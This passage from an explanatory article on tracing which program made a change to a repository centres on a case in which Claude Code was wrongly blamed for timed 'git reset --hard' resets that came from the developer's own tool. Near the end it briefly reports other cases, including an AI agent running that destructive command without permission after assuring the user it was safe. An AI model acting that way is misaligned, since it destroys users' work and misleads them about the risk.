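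Balić recommends a separate account for each agent, records that identify the agent and the run, and human approval before anything goes public. He admits that separate accounts become awkward for someone with thousands of agents. A run identifier would be especially useful in a cleanup because it could distinguish the mistakes of one run from the same agent's good work. Even a bot account doesn't show who gave the instructions, and in the Fedora case it remains unclear who controlled the account.

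### When the first explanation is wrong

The name on a change is only one clue to which program made it, and even stronger evidence can point to the wrong one. In late March 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code was running `git reset --hard` on a project every ten minutes. The command resets tracked files to a chosen commit, discarding any uncommitted changes to them.

*The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) lists more than 95 reflog entries at exact ten-minute intervals. The developer also edited a file and saw the edit disappear at the next interval. Monitoring found no separate Git process at the time of the resets, which seemed to leave Claude Code as the only possible cause.

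The story spread on 29 March through mthwsjc_'s Hacker News discussion, *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo* (2026). About three hours later, the commenter Jarred replied that Claude Code contained no code that ran this command, and guessed that the developer had asked Claude to repeat a task every ten minutes.

Both explanations were wrong. The developer later traced the resets to a tool they had built and were testing on the same computer. It regularly made a folder match the remote copy, and its settings pointed to the folder where Claude Code was working. Zhang reports in *Claude Code's Silent Git Reset* that the tool used GitPython, a library that lets Python programs control Git.

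The monitoring may have missed the tool because it checked only every tenth of a second, and a Git command can finish in less time than that. Zhang suggests instead that libraries like GitPython don't start a separate Git program, which is doubtful because GitPython normally does. A log of every program that started would have been better evidence than repeated snapshots.

The reflog entries showed that something was resetting the folder on a timer, and watching an edit disappear confirmed the damage, but neither identified the cause. A better test would have been to close Claude Code, leave everything else running and wait ten minutes. If the resets had continued, the cause would have had to be something other than Claude Code, and the developer could then have stopped the other programs one at a time until the resets ended.

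The correction didn't reach everyone who had heard the accusation. gentic.news' *Claude AI Agent Executes 'git reset --hard' Without Warning, Erasing Developer's Work* (2026) presented the resets as the agent's own decision. The article was labeled as AI-generated.

The suspicion was still reasonable. Zhang mentions a separate report in which Claude ran the same command without permission after assuring the user it was safe. The surrounding product can also be at fault. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Razumovskiy reported losing uncommitted work during an agent session. Cursor's staff replied that one of the editor's internal operations appeared to have run the commands without asking. They expected the work to be recoverable, because `git stash` saves changes before removing them from the folder, and asked for the stash records to help find what triggered the commands.
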